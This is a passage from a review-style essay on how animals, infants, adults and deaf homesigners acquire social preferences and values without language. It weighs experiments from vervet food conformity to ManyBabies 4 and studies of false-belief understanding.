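Van de Waal and colleagues doubt that the females in the splinter groups were relying on others for information, since these females knew the area and had eaten both colours. They suggest "social conformity", in which an animal acts like others simply to be like them, without any idea that it ought to. *Food culture as a mechanism of social bonding and social identity* develops a similar idea and predicts that monkeys that eat alike will also be closer companions.

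But the females had seen high-ranking monkeys monopolise the blue maize, and may have concluded that it was better even though pink was edible. A habit formed before the split would also explain the result. The two colours now tasted the same, so they lost nothing by sticking to blue.

### Friendlier and less friendly vervets

In *Social dynamics of vervet monkeys are dependent upon group identity*, Kerjean, van de Waal and Canteloup (2023) studied how monkeys treated one another in three of the groups from the corn experiment, which had dealt with food colour. They analysed 84,704 interactions among 247 monkeys over nine years and measured sociality, the share of interactions that were friendly rather than aggressive or submissive.

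One group, Ankhase, was friendlier than the other two for nearly the whole period. After allowing for differences in size, age and sex ratio, the researchers estimated the gap at 11 to 12 percentage points. Females, males, adults and juveniles were all friendlier in Ankhase, and its members returned each other's grooming more evenly.

Six males moved between the three groups, five of them into or out of Ankhase. All five scored higher there, by 13 percentage points on average, but the difference varied. One male scored 0.90 in Ankhase and 0.56 in his next group, while another scored 0.71 and 0.70. A third had only 13 recorded interactions in Ankhase. Scores in all three groups rose over the years. This could explain why the two males that moved into Ankhase became friendlier, but not why two of those that left became clearly less friendly.

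A male's score can also change even if he himself stays the same. Grooming and fighting depend on both monkeys, so a male may have more friendly interactions in Ankhase because that group's members approach him more gently.

Kerjean and colleagues list several other explanations that they could not exclude:

- One group's territory may have more or better food than another's.
- Predators may be a greater threat in some places, and make the monkeys there more tense.
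- The groups may differ genetically, although males move between them.
- Births and deaths may affect how a group behaves.
- Each group had one high-ranking member that was present for all nine years and may have influenced the rest.

The researchers also recorded behaviour whenever they happened to see it, which can make shy monkeys look less sociable than they are. More recent evidence makes a genetic or ecological explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* reports that up to six neighbouring vervet groups at the site form a single genetic population and live in overlapping areas with similar ecology. It also cites evidence that three neighbouring chimpanzee communities keep different preferences in nut-cracking tools, although females often move between them.

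### Field evidence on the three tests

The corn experiment provides the best field evidence on the effect of exposure to others, because the researchers decided which colour each group would prefer. Researchers studying social behaviour have to rule out other causes one at a time. Forest Troop's history makes several of these causes unlikely, but an experimenter would want to repeat it in other troops.

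Some evidence suggests that social styles carry over to new situations. Forest Troop males were mild towards weaker rivals as well as towards females. In an earlier study that Kerjean and colleagues cite, Ankhase females were also more tolerant of one another when feeding. But these are observations of whole groups, and nobody has tested whether an immigrant male's new friendliness extends to an unfamiliar situation.

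A social style may last in a group without lasting in individuals that leave it. Forest Troop's style outlasted the males that began it, but each later male was still living among the females that seem to have sustained it. The vervet males suggest that an individual may lose a style after moving to a new group. The male whose score fell from 0.90 to 0.56 on leaving Ankhase scored 0.52 in his second year in the new group. Such a full adjustment is good evidence that his new companions influenced him, but it also suggests that he had not kept whatever he had picked up in Ankhase.

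Female baboons can be just as adaptable. *Activity budgets, social behavior, and fitness outcomes* describes two wild baboon groups in Amboseli, Kenya, that merged. At first the females preferred to groom members of their former group, but this preference disappeared after three months. If two groups with different styles of social behaviour merged, researchers could see whether the females kept their old style or took up a new one.

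The females in the vervet splinter groups are the best example of a socially learned preference that lasted in individuals, although it concerned only the colour of their food. No one has tested how much they would give up for it. Researchers could put less maize in the blue box, or make the maize there slightly bitter, and see at what point the females switched to pink.

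## What infants expect and prefer before they speak

Developmental psychologists study infants by showing them short scenes and recording their reactions. They cannot watch an infant join another group, as a young male vervet does, and would not have strangers rear one for an experiment. Many of the scenes show how characters treat one another, so these studies are more directly about values than most of the animal experiments are. But babies can react in only a few simple ways, and researchers disagree about what the reactions mean.

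### Reaching, looking and pupil size

In a reaching test, a baby watches a puppet show, and then an experimenter offers it two of the characters. The one it touches first counts as its choice. This is the most direct measure of what a baby prefers, though it doesn't show why. Each baby usually chooses only once, and a single reach may mean little. Soleimani, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, note that babies reach inconsistently before four months and that infants tend to repeat a response they have already made.

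Even newborns can look, so many experiments measure how long a baby watches something. When two scenes play side by side, researchers usually take a longer look at one as a sign of preference. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, they let the baby get used to one scene, then show it one outcome that makes sense and one that doesn't. A longer look at the odd outcome is a sign of surprise. A long look can therefore mean that a baby likes something or that it expected something else. When Margoni and Surian pooled studies of infants' preferences in 2018, they left out those that measured only looking time, because they thought looking time measured expectations.

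Critics suspect that babies simply look longer at anything that looks new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues tested this in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (2024), using 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The studies covered objects and simple actions, such as a ball that rolls off a platform and hovers in the air. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at an unexpected event than at an expected one, and 1.7 seconds longer at an expected event with new visual details than at the scene they had got used to.

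Infants' reactions to new visual details and to unexpected events varied independently. Infants reacted more strongly to new details if their interest in the first scene had dropped more, but this was not true of unexpected events. Surprise therefore seems to be more than a reaction to new sights. Both effects are small, at 0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations, so an experiment with 20 or 30 babies could easily miss or exaggerate them. One of two statistical checks also suggested that journals had favoured studies that found surprise.

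Pupils widen when a person is surprised or thinking hard, and an eye-tracker can record this in a baby. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to match the brightness of the scenes they show. A wider pupil suggests that a baby found something unexpected or demanding, but it doesn't show whether the baby liked it.

### Helpers and hinderers on a hill

The best-known reaching experiment is in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants repeatedly watched a character try and fail to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. If babies chose at random, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in a million tries.

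Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the hinderer, so they seem to have been both drawn to the helper and put off by the hinderer. Neither character had helped or harmed the infants themselves. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin and colleagues argued that the infants were judging as unaffected third parties, and that this is one component of genuine moral judgement.

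The infants may instead have liked something about how the characters moved. Scarf and colleagues argued in 2012 that bouncing and collisions in the show could explain the choices. Experimenters have often run control versions in which the characters push a lifeless object, and infants chose at random in these. Critics reply that no control can match every movement in the original show.

Some later studies failed to find the preference, so 37 laboratories on five continents tested it together in a project called ManyBabies 4. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), including Hamlin, report the result in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, 567 of whom provided usable data.

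In the social version, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the helper. In the non-social version, in which the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 per cent, and the two figures did not differ significantly from each other.

### Why the preference may have disappeared

Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. The procedure may also be a poor way to detect it.

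If no such preference exists, the many earlier positive results need another explanation, such as luck or the characters' movements. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis that takes account of the failed replication, combined 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months. The experiments included characters that helped others, comforted them or shared fairly. Overall, 64 per cent of infants preferred the kinder character, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 61 to 68 per cent.

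The true figure may be lower, because larger studies found smaller effects. This could happen if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished, although the meta-analysis found no evidence of publication bias. It seems less likely that the preference develops late, since it was about as strong in younger infants as in older ones.

A simple calculation shows how much the unreliability of reaching could explain. Suppose every infant prefers the helper, but only a fraction f of reaches express this preference and the rest are random. The share of infants choosing the helper is then

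f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

If every infant has the preference and 64 per cent of reaches match it, then about seven reaches in ten are random, and half of those match by chance. If about half of the 567 infants saw the social version, its result has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share is at most about 55 per cent. That is consistent with a universal preference only if at least nine reaches in ten were random. Many infants may instead have no preference.

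Something about the hill show may have weakened the effect. The meta-analysis found that the size of the preference differed between live shows and films, so details of presentation seem to matter. In the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin said she had recently had difficulty replicating classic findings in the laboratory but not online. If other researchers have the same experience, laboratory visits may be part of the problem, but an interview is weak evidence until somebody publishes a proper comparison.

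#### Evidence from brain activity

Soleimani and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 36 six-month-olds and 37 twelve-month-olds instead of relying on reaching. The infants watched a toy cow try to open a box while one cat helped and another hindered it by jumping on the lid, then saw still pictures of the two cats. A signal that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for the hinderer than for the helper, but a signal they associate with attention did not differ.

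This suggests that infants can tell the two characters apart and that the difference is partly social, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer the helper. In a 2015 experiment with the hill show, the same social signal was stronger for the helper, so its strength does not simply measure liking. Soleimani and colleagues also found no difference between helping and hindering in brain activity associated with wanting to approach or avoid something. More than half of the infants they tested were too fussy or inattentive to include, or dropped out for other reasons.

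### What infants expect a group to approve of

Most people welcome help, so a baby may like helpers without having learned a norm. To study norms, researchers need behaviour that is neither good nor bad in itself. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) used actions such as knocking two balls together. They tested 11-month-olds from Leipzig, whom they describe as preverbal.

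In each cartoon, one character performed an action and a second copied it. The first character gave the second a happy look and a cheerful "hey". A third character then either copied the action or did something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The other two welcomed it with happy faces and moved towards it, or made an angry sound and turned away. This gave four conditions:

| Third character | The others welcome it | The others reject it |
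|---|---|---|
| Does the same as the others | Pupils did not widen | Pupils widened |
| Does something different | Pupils widened | Pupils did not widen |

The infants' pupils widened when the group rejected a character that conformed or accepted one that didn't (p = 0.019 for the combined pattern). If the infants had reacted only to angry faces, their pupils would have widened whenever the group rejected somebody, and if they had reacted only to a new action, whenever the third character did something different, but neither happened. Each action also appeared as conforming in some cartoons and as deviant in others, so the infants must have noticed what the first two characters did.

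This is a single experiment with usable pupil data from 29 infants. Köster and Hepach predicted in advance, in a registered plan, that infants would look longer and their pupils would widen, but they found no such effect on looking time (p = 0.257). They suggest that looking time is less sensitive to this sort of surprise, or that five seconds was too short to measure it. They also lengthened the baseline period for pupil size from half a second to two seconds, because the shorter period left too few usable trials. The result needs to be replicated before it can support firm conclusions.

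#### An "ought" or a prediction

The infants may have expected the group to reject a deviant without having any view of their own. A new prisoner soon learns what makes the guards angry, and would be surprised if they smiled at it, but he need not think that the guards are right or that anyone ought to obey them. Köster and Hepach acknowledge that their pupil measure reflects what infants expect others to approve of, and doesn't directly measure the infants' own approval.

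They also consider the objection that the infants have only a descriptive understanding, which links conformity to approval, and lack a prescriptive one that applies to other characters in other settings. They favour the view that infants understand norms implicitly before they can protest violations. I think the data fit the more modest interpretation equally well. On either view, the infants connected a shared pattern of behaviour with the responses that help sustain it, which are two parts of a norm. There is no evidence that the infants wanted to conform. Schmidt and Rakoczy look for objections from uninvolved bystanders, and would not count a widened pupil as an objection.

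The infants may expect those who act alike to like each other, and so may have taken a happy face as a sign of friendship rather than approval. This is plausible because, in earlier experiments, six-month-olds expected a character that imitated a group's sound or movement to join that group.

It is also unclear where the expectation came from. Each cartoon began with a character being friendly to one that copied it. An infant could learn from this to expect the next copier to be welcomed, but would need a further inference to be surprised when the group welcomed a character that did something else. The infants probably had some expectation before they watched the cartoons. They may have learned it from seeing people smile and frown during their first 11 months, or it may have needed little experience.

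Köster and Hepach ran a control test to see whether infants simply associate any consistent event with a happy response. Objects moved by themselves, consistently or inconsistently, and two characters then responded happily or angrily. The infants' pupils showed no sign of such an association, but the test used one trial per condition and only 19 infants, so it could easily have missed an effect.

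The infants' own behavior would be a better test of whether they had taken up a norm. After the cartoon, researchers could hand an infant the two balls and see whether it knocks them together, even if throwing them is more fun.

### Newborns watching grey balls

A five-day-old has had much less time than an 11-month-old to learn from other people. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* by Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), newborns at a hospital in Catania, Sicily, watched pairs of animations of faceless grey balls, shown side by side. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one animation and backed away from it in the other. In the next two experiments, one ball helped or hindered another that was trying to climb a slope.

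| Experiment | Kinder scene | Less kind scene |
|---|---|---|
| 1: approaching or avoiding | 44.5 seconds | 25.1 seconds |
| 2: helping or hindering | 45.6 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| 3: repeat of experiment 2 | 45.2 seconds | 28.2 seconds |

Each row gives the average looking time of 18 newborns, 14 of whom looked longer at the kinder scene. Other newborns saw control versions of the first two experiments, in which one ball was a lifeless object, and showed no significant overall preference.

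Geraci and colleagues argue that the newborns could hardly have learned this preference. The babies couldn't have seen balls on slopes in the womb, and people who approach a newborn may be about to cuddle it or prick its heel for a blood test. In the University of British Columbia's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin, who also worked on the experiment, adds that babies of this age sleep a lot and see poorly at a distance.

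The preregistered repeat of the helping experiment makes a chance result less likely. The researchers could not repeat the control, however, because the lead researcher was moving to another university and lost access to newborns. The missing control matters because the one in experiment 2 was not entirely neutral. In the first of its two trials, newborns looked longer at a lifeless ball being pushed down (22.8 seconds) than at one being pushed up (12.9 seconds). The preference for helping in experiment 2 also appeared only in the first trial, though the repeat showed no sign of such a change between trials.

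The meaning of the longer looks is also uncertain. A newborn may watch helping longer because it likes the helping, or because two balls moving up a slope together hold its attention. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have responded to how well the balls' movements matched, without any sense of good or bad. They suggest that the visual system itself may pick out some kinds of social interaction, which would explain how babies with so little experience could tell them apart.

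The newborn study does not refute ManyBabies 4, because it measured looking instead of reaching and tested far fewer babies, all from one hospital. If both results are right, an early tendency to watch helpful interactions does not reliably lead infants to reach for the helper some months later. I give ManyBabies 4 more weight on whether infants prefer helpers in the hill show, and I consider the newborn study promising evidence that some social preferences need very little experience.

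### What an inborn preference could do

If newborns do prefer helping, nobody passed this preference on to them, because they have seen almost nothing of what others do. But it could influence what they learn later. In 2007 Hamlin told Catharine Paddock of Medical News Today that babies who spend more time with positive people might get "a different set of learning inputs". A baby that watches helpful people longer sees more of how and whom they help. It may also get more smiles from them. Two babies born with the same preference could acquire different values if the people around them help in different ways or exclude different outsiders. Similarly, laboratory monkeys' fear of snakes depends on both inheritance and what they see others do.

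Inborn preferences also make transmission harder to detect. If parents and children both value helping, the children may have learned this from their parents, or both may have been born with the preference. To separate these explanations, researchers need to compare infants whose caregivers treat people differently, and rule out inherited differences between the families. None of the experiments on helpers or group approval described here made such a comparison.

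Studying arbitrary behaviour avoids part of this problem. Babies are unlikely to be born with a view on whether to knock two balls together or throw them, just as vervets are unlikely to be born preferring blue maize in one group and pink in the next. Researchers could have the adults around some infants show pleasure at one action, and the adults around other infants show pleasure at the alternative. If each infant later chose the action its own adults had liked, even when those adults were absent and the other action earned a more attractive toy, the difference would be hard to explain by anything the infants were born with.

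## How people take up values without words

An infant that expects a group to welcome conformity has learned something about the group, but may not have adopted any of its values. Some experiments test this more directly by letting infants act after they have seen how an adult feels about something, and the best known of these is about fear.

### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

Infants who are unsure about something often look at another person's reaction and act on it, which psychologists call social referencing. Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, tested this on a "visual cliff", a table whose surface seems to drop away beneath a sheet of safety glass, in this case by 30 centimetres. Each one-year-old's mother stood on the far side with a happy or a fearful face and was not allowed to speak or gesture. According to Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016),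 in *Decisions at the Brink*, 74 per cent of the infants crossed when the mother looked happy, and none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid crossed.

A frightened face does not always have this effect. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* describes a version with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly 75 per cent of the infants did not look at their mothers, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway. The infants apparently used the face as evidence about whether the surface was safe, and ignored it when they could judge for themselves. They presumably disliked falling already, so when a mother's face did influence them, it changed a belief and not a value. Laboratory monkeys that learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened companion may also be acquiring a belief rather than a value.

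Karasik and colleagues also have several criticisms of the original experiment. Each infant had only one trial, so nobody could compare how the same infant responded to both faces. About 40 per cent of the infants dropped out, perhaps because a frozen expression is upsetting. Most infants did not look at their mothers before crossing. Of the 17 infants in the fearful condition, 11 crawled over the edge before turning back and would have fallen without the glass.

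Later experiments used real slopes, with an experimenter ready to catch the infant. The researchers first found the steepest slope that each infant could manage. Experienced walkers of 18 months followed their mothers' advice on slopes near this limit, but ignored it on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly too steep. When the researchers put them in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, they became unsure about shallow slopes and followed their mothers' advice there too. By contrast, 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them, and in more than half when their mothers discouraged them.

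The experienced infants weighed their mothers' advice against what they could see and feel, and went down plainly safe slopes even when their mothers discouraged them. Infants who had adopted their mothers' dislike of a slope would have avoided it even when it was plainly safe.

Other people's emotions can also influence how infants treat objects. *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration* describes an experiment by Mumme and Fernald in which infants watched a video of an actor reacting to an object and could then play with it. Twelve-month-olds avoided the object if the actor had reacted negatively to it, but ten-month-olds did not. Since the actor was not in the room, the older infants were not simply obeying her. They may still have concluded that the object was dangerous, which would again be a belief.

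### Whether a liking belongs to one person or to everyone

An infant who sees an adult smile at a toy could conclude that this adult likes the toy, or that the toy is good. Only the conclusion that it is good gives the infant a reason to like it too.

Henderson and Woodward (2012) found that nine-month-olds who heard one person name an object expected a second person to use the same name. The infants did not expect the second person to share the first one's preference for an object. Novack, Henderson and Woodward (2014), in *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Generalize Novel Signed Labels, but Not Preferences Across Individuals*, found the same difference when the names were hand signs instead of spoken words.

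In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (Liu and Sun, 2018), 13-month-old Chinese infants watched an actor repeatedly choose one of two differently shaped objects. The researchers then changed the objects' colours and positions. The infants looked longer when the same actor switched to the other shape, so they seem to have expected her preference to extend to similar objects. They did not extend this expectation to a new actor.

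By about their first birthday, infants seem to expect other people to share the words they learn, but to treat a liking as personal to whoever has it. This is sensible, since people's tastes differ, but it makes values harder to pass on. An adult who wants an infant to share a liking may have to show that it is more than a personal taste.

In *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013), 18-month-olds watched an adult express emotions towards objects. The adult first addressed some of the infants with communicative signals, and these infants expected other people to feel the same way about the objects. The other infants merely saw the adult react. They treated the reaction as that adult's own attitude and did not expect anyone else to share it.

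The result concerns what infants expected of other people, and not which objects they would choose for themselves.

### Teaching about kinds by showing one example

Egyed and colleagues take their result as support for natural pedagogy, a theory that Csibra and Gergely developed. According to this theory, human communication is adapted for teaching general knowledge, and infants are ready to learn from such teaching before they can talk. Csibra and Shamsudheen (2015), in *Nonverbal Generics*, set out what the infant has to do:

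1. Recognise that somebody is addressing it. The clues are ostensive signals, such as eye contact, the sing-song intonation that adults use with babies, or the baby's own name.
2. Work out what the person is communicating about, for example by following a gaze or a pointing finger.
3. Extend what the person shows about this object to other objects of the same kind.

A generic sentence, such as "cats have four legs", is about a whole kind. Csibra and Shamsudheen propose that a demonstration can be a nonverbal generic. On their account, infants may not need to generalise from the object in front of them, because they treat it from the start as a symbol of its kind, much as they will later treat a word.

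If this is right, an adult could teach a general evaluation without speaking. Suppose a father catches his daughter's eye, points at a mushroom and grimaces. She would learn that mushrooms like this are bad, not just that her father dislikes this one. However, the theory is mostly about tools and other objects, and may not extend to learning how to treat people.

Critics doubt that ostensive signals have a special role. In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues showed six-month-olds a person who turned to look at an object. The infants followed the person's gaze if the person had first looked into their eyes, or had looked down and shivered, which is striking but communicates nothing to the infant. They did not follow it if the person had simply looked down. The researchers conclude that grabbing the infant's attention is enough, and that a central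 claim of the theory is false.

Their experiment is evidence against the theory's account of gaze following at six months, but is weaker evidence about what Egyed and colleagues found at 18 months. Extra attention might help an infant remember what an adult liked, but it doesn't obviously explain why the infant would think other people like it too. There is also some evidence that infants can recognise communication in an unfamiliar form. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, 13-month-olds watched two agents take turns producing varied sequences of signals that were new to them, and treated the exchange as passing on information.

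Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, accept that infants learn from such communication but deny that it is independent of language. They argue that the gestures infants make and understand at around ten months, such as pointing something out to somebody, already express a developing capacity for language. If so, an infant who learns from a grimace and a pointing finger is relying on that capacity even though no words are used, and an ape or a robot might not learn from the same signals.

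### Toddlers who correct a partner

By 18 months, some children object when a partner departs from what an adult has shown them. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, tested this with arbitrary games.

In the more informative of two experiments, an adult showed each of 60 infants where to put two objects, for example a toy pig in a yellow box and a toy horse in a green one. She told half the infants that each object "must go in here". She told the rest that it could go in either box, and made clear that she was just choosing one. After the infant had a turn, the adult turned away, and a puppet put both objects in the opposite boxes.

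Infants corrected the puppet in 26 per cent of trials when the adult had presented her way as the required one, and in 10 per cent when she had presented it as her own choice (p = 0.028). They might point to the right box, move the pig there for the puppet or say "No!" In the other experiment, infants intervened in 22 per cent of trials when the adult had presented an action as an existing game, and in 8 per cent when she had presented it as something she had just made up.

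In the experiment with the pig and the horse, the infants copied the adult's placements equally often in both conditions. But they treated somebody else who did it another way differently in the two conditions, as one would expect if they had learned a simple norm in one and somebody's preference in the other. They also applied the norm to a partner who had been absent during the lesson. Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as an expectation about how "you" should act when "we" play, which they think comes before the idea of a rule that binds everybody.

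Still, the infants let most of the puppet's mistakes pass. Some of those who intervened may have wanted to help the puppet do what they thought it intended. Schmidt and colleagues designed the experiment with the boxes to make this less likely by letting the infants undo what the puppet had done, but an infant who moved the pig may have been helping anyway. The infants also gave up nothing to make the corrections, so the corrections don't show how much they cared.

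The lesson was also partly verbal, since the adult said "must" or "can" as well as nodding and pointing. In the experiment with the boxes, infants whose parents thought they understood more normative language, such as "wrong" and "This is how we do it!", corrected the puppet more often in the "must" condition (a correlation of 0.44). The correlation fell to 0.12 and was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for how much other language the infants understood. In the other experiment, the link with normative language remained after the same adjustment. It is therefore unclear whether words about norms matter in particular, or whether children who are advanced in one way tend to be advanced in others.

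### Giving food to a stranger at 19 months

Giving away food is a greater sacrifice than correcting a puppet. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) had an unfamiliar adult drop a piece of fruit where a 19-month-old could reach it and the adult could not. When the adult reached for the fruit and failed to get it, more than half the infants picked it up and gave it to her. When she did not try to get it back, only 4 per cent did.

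In a second experiment the researchers tested infants who were due for a meal and so likely to want the fruit themselves. More than a third gave it to the adult who was reaching for it, and none gave it to the adult who wasn't. It seems that at least some infants will help a stranger by giving up something they want.

Infants with siblings, and those from some cultural backgrounds, were more likely to share. This finding later inspired an experiment with AI agents. It is the part of the study that bears on how values are passed on, but it is also the weakest part, because the infants were not randomly assigned to families. A child with an older brother may have learned to share from him, or may have had more practice at handing things over. Families from different backgrounds may also differ in income, inherited temperament, or how used the children are to strangers. The experiment shows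 that infants share even when it leaves them worse off, but not how much of this they learned from their families.

### Adults who took on another person's idea of fairness

Researchers can control what adults learn from another person more closely than what infants learn at home. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, 200 American adults played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often reject offers that give them much less than the proposer, but they seldom reject offers that unfairly favour them.

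The participants first responded to offers for themselves. They then decided on behalf of another player, the Teacher, and after each decision learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Half had a Teacher who usually rejected unfair offers, whether they left the Teacher with less or with more. The other half had a Teacher who rejected only offers that left the Teacher with less. Afterwards the participants played for themselves again.

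People who had served the stricter Teacher became more likely than the other group to turn down offers that favoured them. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the offer gave them 70 per cent of the money, and 15 points when it gave them 90 per cent. They also came to rate such offers about one point more unfair on a seven-point scale.

A second experiment tested whether people had learned more than how to respond to particular offers. This time, the participants got no feedback about the most unequal offers, but those with the stricter Teacher still became 12 percentage points more likely than the other group to reject an offer of 90 per cent.

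A formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt shows why somebody might generalise in this way. For a person who gets the larger share, the value of accepting an offer is

own share − g × (own share − other's share),

where g measures how much guilt the person feels about being ahead. An offer of 70 out of 100 is worth 70 − 40g, which is negative if g is above 1.75. An offer of 90 is worth 90 − 80g, which is negative if g is above about 1.13. Rejecting is worth 0, so anyone guilty enough to reject 70 should reject 90 as well. A learner who works out the Teacher's g can therefore predict a response that the Teacher has never shown. A learner who stores a separate response to each offer can't.

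The researchers compared both sorts of model with people's choices. The model that inferred the Teacher's levels of guilt and envy fitted best, even compared with a reinforcement-learning model that could apply what it learned from one offer to similar offers.

These experiments do well on two of the three tests for a transmitted value. The preference carried over to new offers and to decisions people made for themselves, and acting on it cost them money. But the final round came right after the lesson, so the experiments don't show whether the change would last a week. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

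Another weakness of the comparison is that both Teachers had consistent preferences. The more self-interested Teacher accepted every offer that favoured the Teacher, and may have taught people to feel less guilty about such offers. The journal eLife rated the evidence "incomplete" in its published assessment, partly for this reason. A comparison with a Teacher who had no consistent preference would help show which Teacher caused the difference. If the more self-interested Teacher did, people would still have taken on a Teacher's attitude to fairness, in this case a more self-interested one.

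Nobody in the experiments stated a principle or gave a reason, but the participants had language, had read instructions, and saw the Teacher rate some offers on a scale from "strongly unfair" to "strongly fair". They already had a concept of fairness and only had to adjust how they applied it. A learner that had never talked about fairness might find the same feedback much harder to interpret.

### The speech that surrounds infants

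Infants have much less language than these adults, but speech surrounds them from birth. An 18-month-old has heard "no", "good girl" and "give it to your sister" thousands of times. Even when an experimenter says nothing, the infant may understand her expression or gesture partly because the infant has so often seen similar ones accompanied by words. Karasik and colleagues cite a later visual-cliff study in which the mother's voice was especially important to whether infants crossed.

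A silent experiment can therefore show that an infant learns something without words on that occasion, but not that a child who had never been exposed to language would learn it too. Raising a child without language to find out would be unethical, but some deaf people grow up with very little access to language.

### Memories of a childhood without language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. If the family is poor or lives far from a suitable school, the child may reach adulthood without learning any language. Such people have usually invented gestures, called homesign, that they use with their families.

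Observers have long wondered what deaf people without schooling think about right and wrong. In 1855 Peet, an American teacher of the deaf, discussed some who attended worship "with apparent enjoyment and devotion". Some of his contemporaries believed that God must have specially revealed himself to these worshippers. Peet thought this explanation unnecessary, since they could have been imitating those around them. Their behaviour does not settle what they valued, because they may have revered something or may have enjoyed being with their families on a quiet morning.

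People who learn language late can describe their lives before it. In *Thought before language* (1892), the philosopher and psychologist William James published the recollections of Theophilus d'Estrella, a deaf artist and teacher who learned no formal language until he went to school at about nine. D'Estrella remembered having a conscience before then.

If he was right, a child can develop a sense of right and wrong without a shared language. But he described his childhood some thirty years later, in words he had learned since, and may have read later ideas into it. He had also used home signs as a child, and lived among people who could show him when they were pleased or angry.

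Other people remember much less. Neuroanthropology's *Life without language* (2010) discusses Ildefonso, a deaf man from Mexico whom Susan Schaller described in a book. His hearing parents could not teach him to sign. He managed without language partly by copying others, and began to learn one at 27. When Schaller later pressed him about his earlier life, he said that he didn't remember and that he thought differently now. If learning a language changes thought this much, d'Estrella's clear memories should be treated with some caution.

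### What homesigners understand about other people

Researchers can avoid the problem of memory by testing adults who still have no conventional language. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four deaf homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 26 to 35, to find out whether a lifetime of watching people is enough to learn how others think.

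They compared the homesigners with two other groups. Six were deaf people who as children had helped to create Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged when a centre for special education in Managua brought deaf pupils together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eight were hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. The homesigners had hardly been to school either, so without this second group, lack of schooling alone could have explained a difference from the signers.

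In the main tests, participants had to predict what someone with a false belief would do, which required setting aside what they themselves knew. In one test, each participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate with four, and then discovered that those four were ceramic fakes. The participant then had to predict which plate a newcomer who had seen none of this would choose. In the other test, participants learned that a matchbox contained a key and had to predict whether a newcomer would match the box with something to light or with a lock. The researchers explained the tasks through gestures and practice, and paid for correct predictions.

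| Group | Passed the biscuit test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Early users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners systematically predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real biscuits, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes. They had no trouble with related tasks that did not involve beliefs, such as working out what somebody sitting opposite them could see. Gagne and Coppola conclude that years of watching others cannot make up for the lack of a shared language.

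Four people is a very small sample, however. If each homesigner had the same one-in-two chance of passing the biscuit test as the Spanish speakers, all four would still fail one time in 16. Hearing experimenters ran the tests, and deaf people often find that hearing people know things they missed. A homesigner might therefore assume that a hearing newcomer knows about the fakes.

Following the same people over time is more informative. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, studied adolescent and adult users of Nicaraguan Sign Language for two years. In one of the stories they used, according to Scientific American, two boys put a toy under a bed, then one boy leaves and the other moves the toy. To understand the story, a viewer has to realise that the boy who left still believes the toy is under the bed.

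Adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think", and failed the false-belief tests. Those whose language developed during the two years also got better at understanding false beliefs. They all had plenty of social experience before the study, so their improvement suggests that language itself helped. Age and social experience alone don't seem to be enough, since five of the six signers in Gagne and Coppola's study had taken a similar test ten years earlier and did no better the second time.

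Studies of deaf children suggest the same. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that children who were late to learn language were also late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that used hardly any words. Those who did better had larger vocabularies and understood sentences such as "He thinks that the toy is under the bed". The relationship is less clear among adults. In one study discussed in the review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, neither sign-language ability nor the age of learning to sign predicted how well deaf young adults did on advanced tests. However, the tests were probably written, which may have put some participants at a disadvantage.

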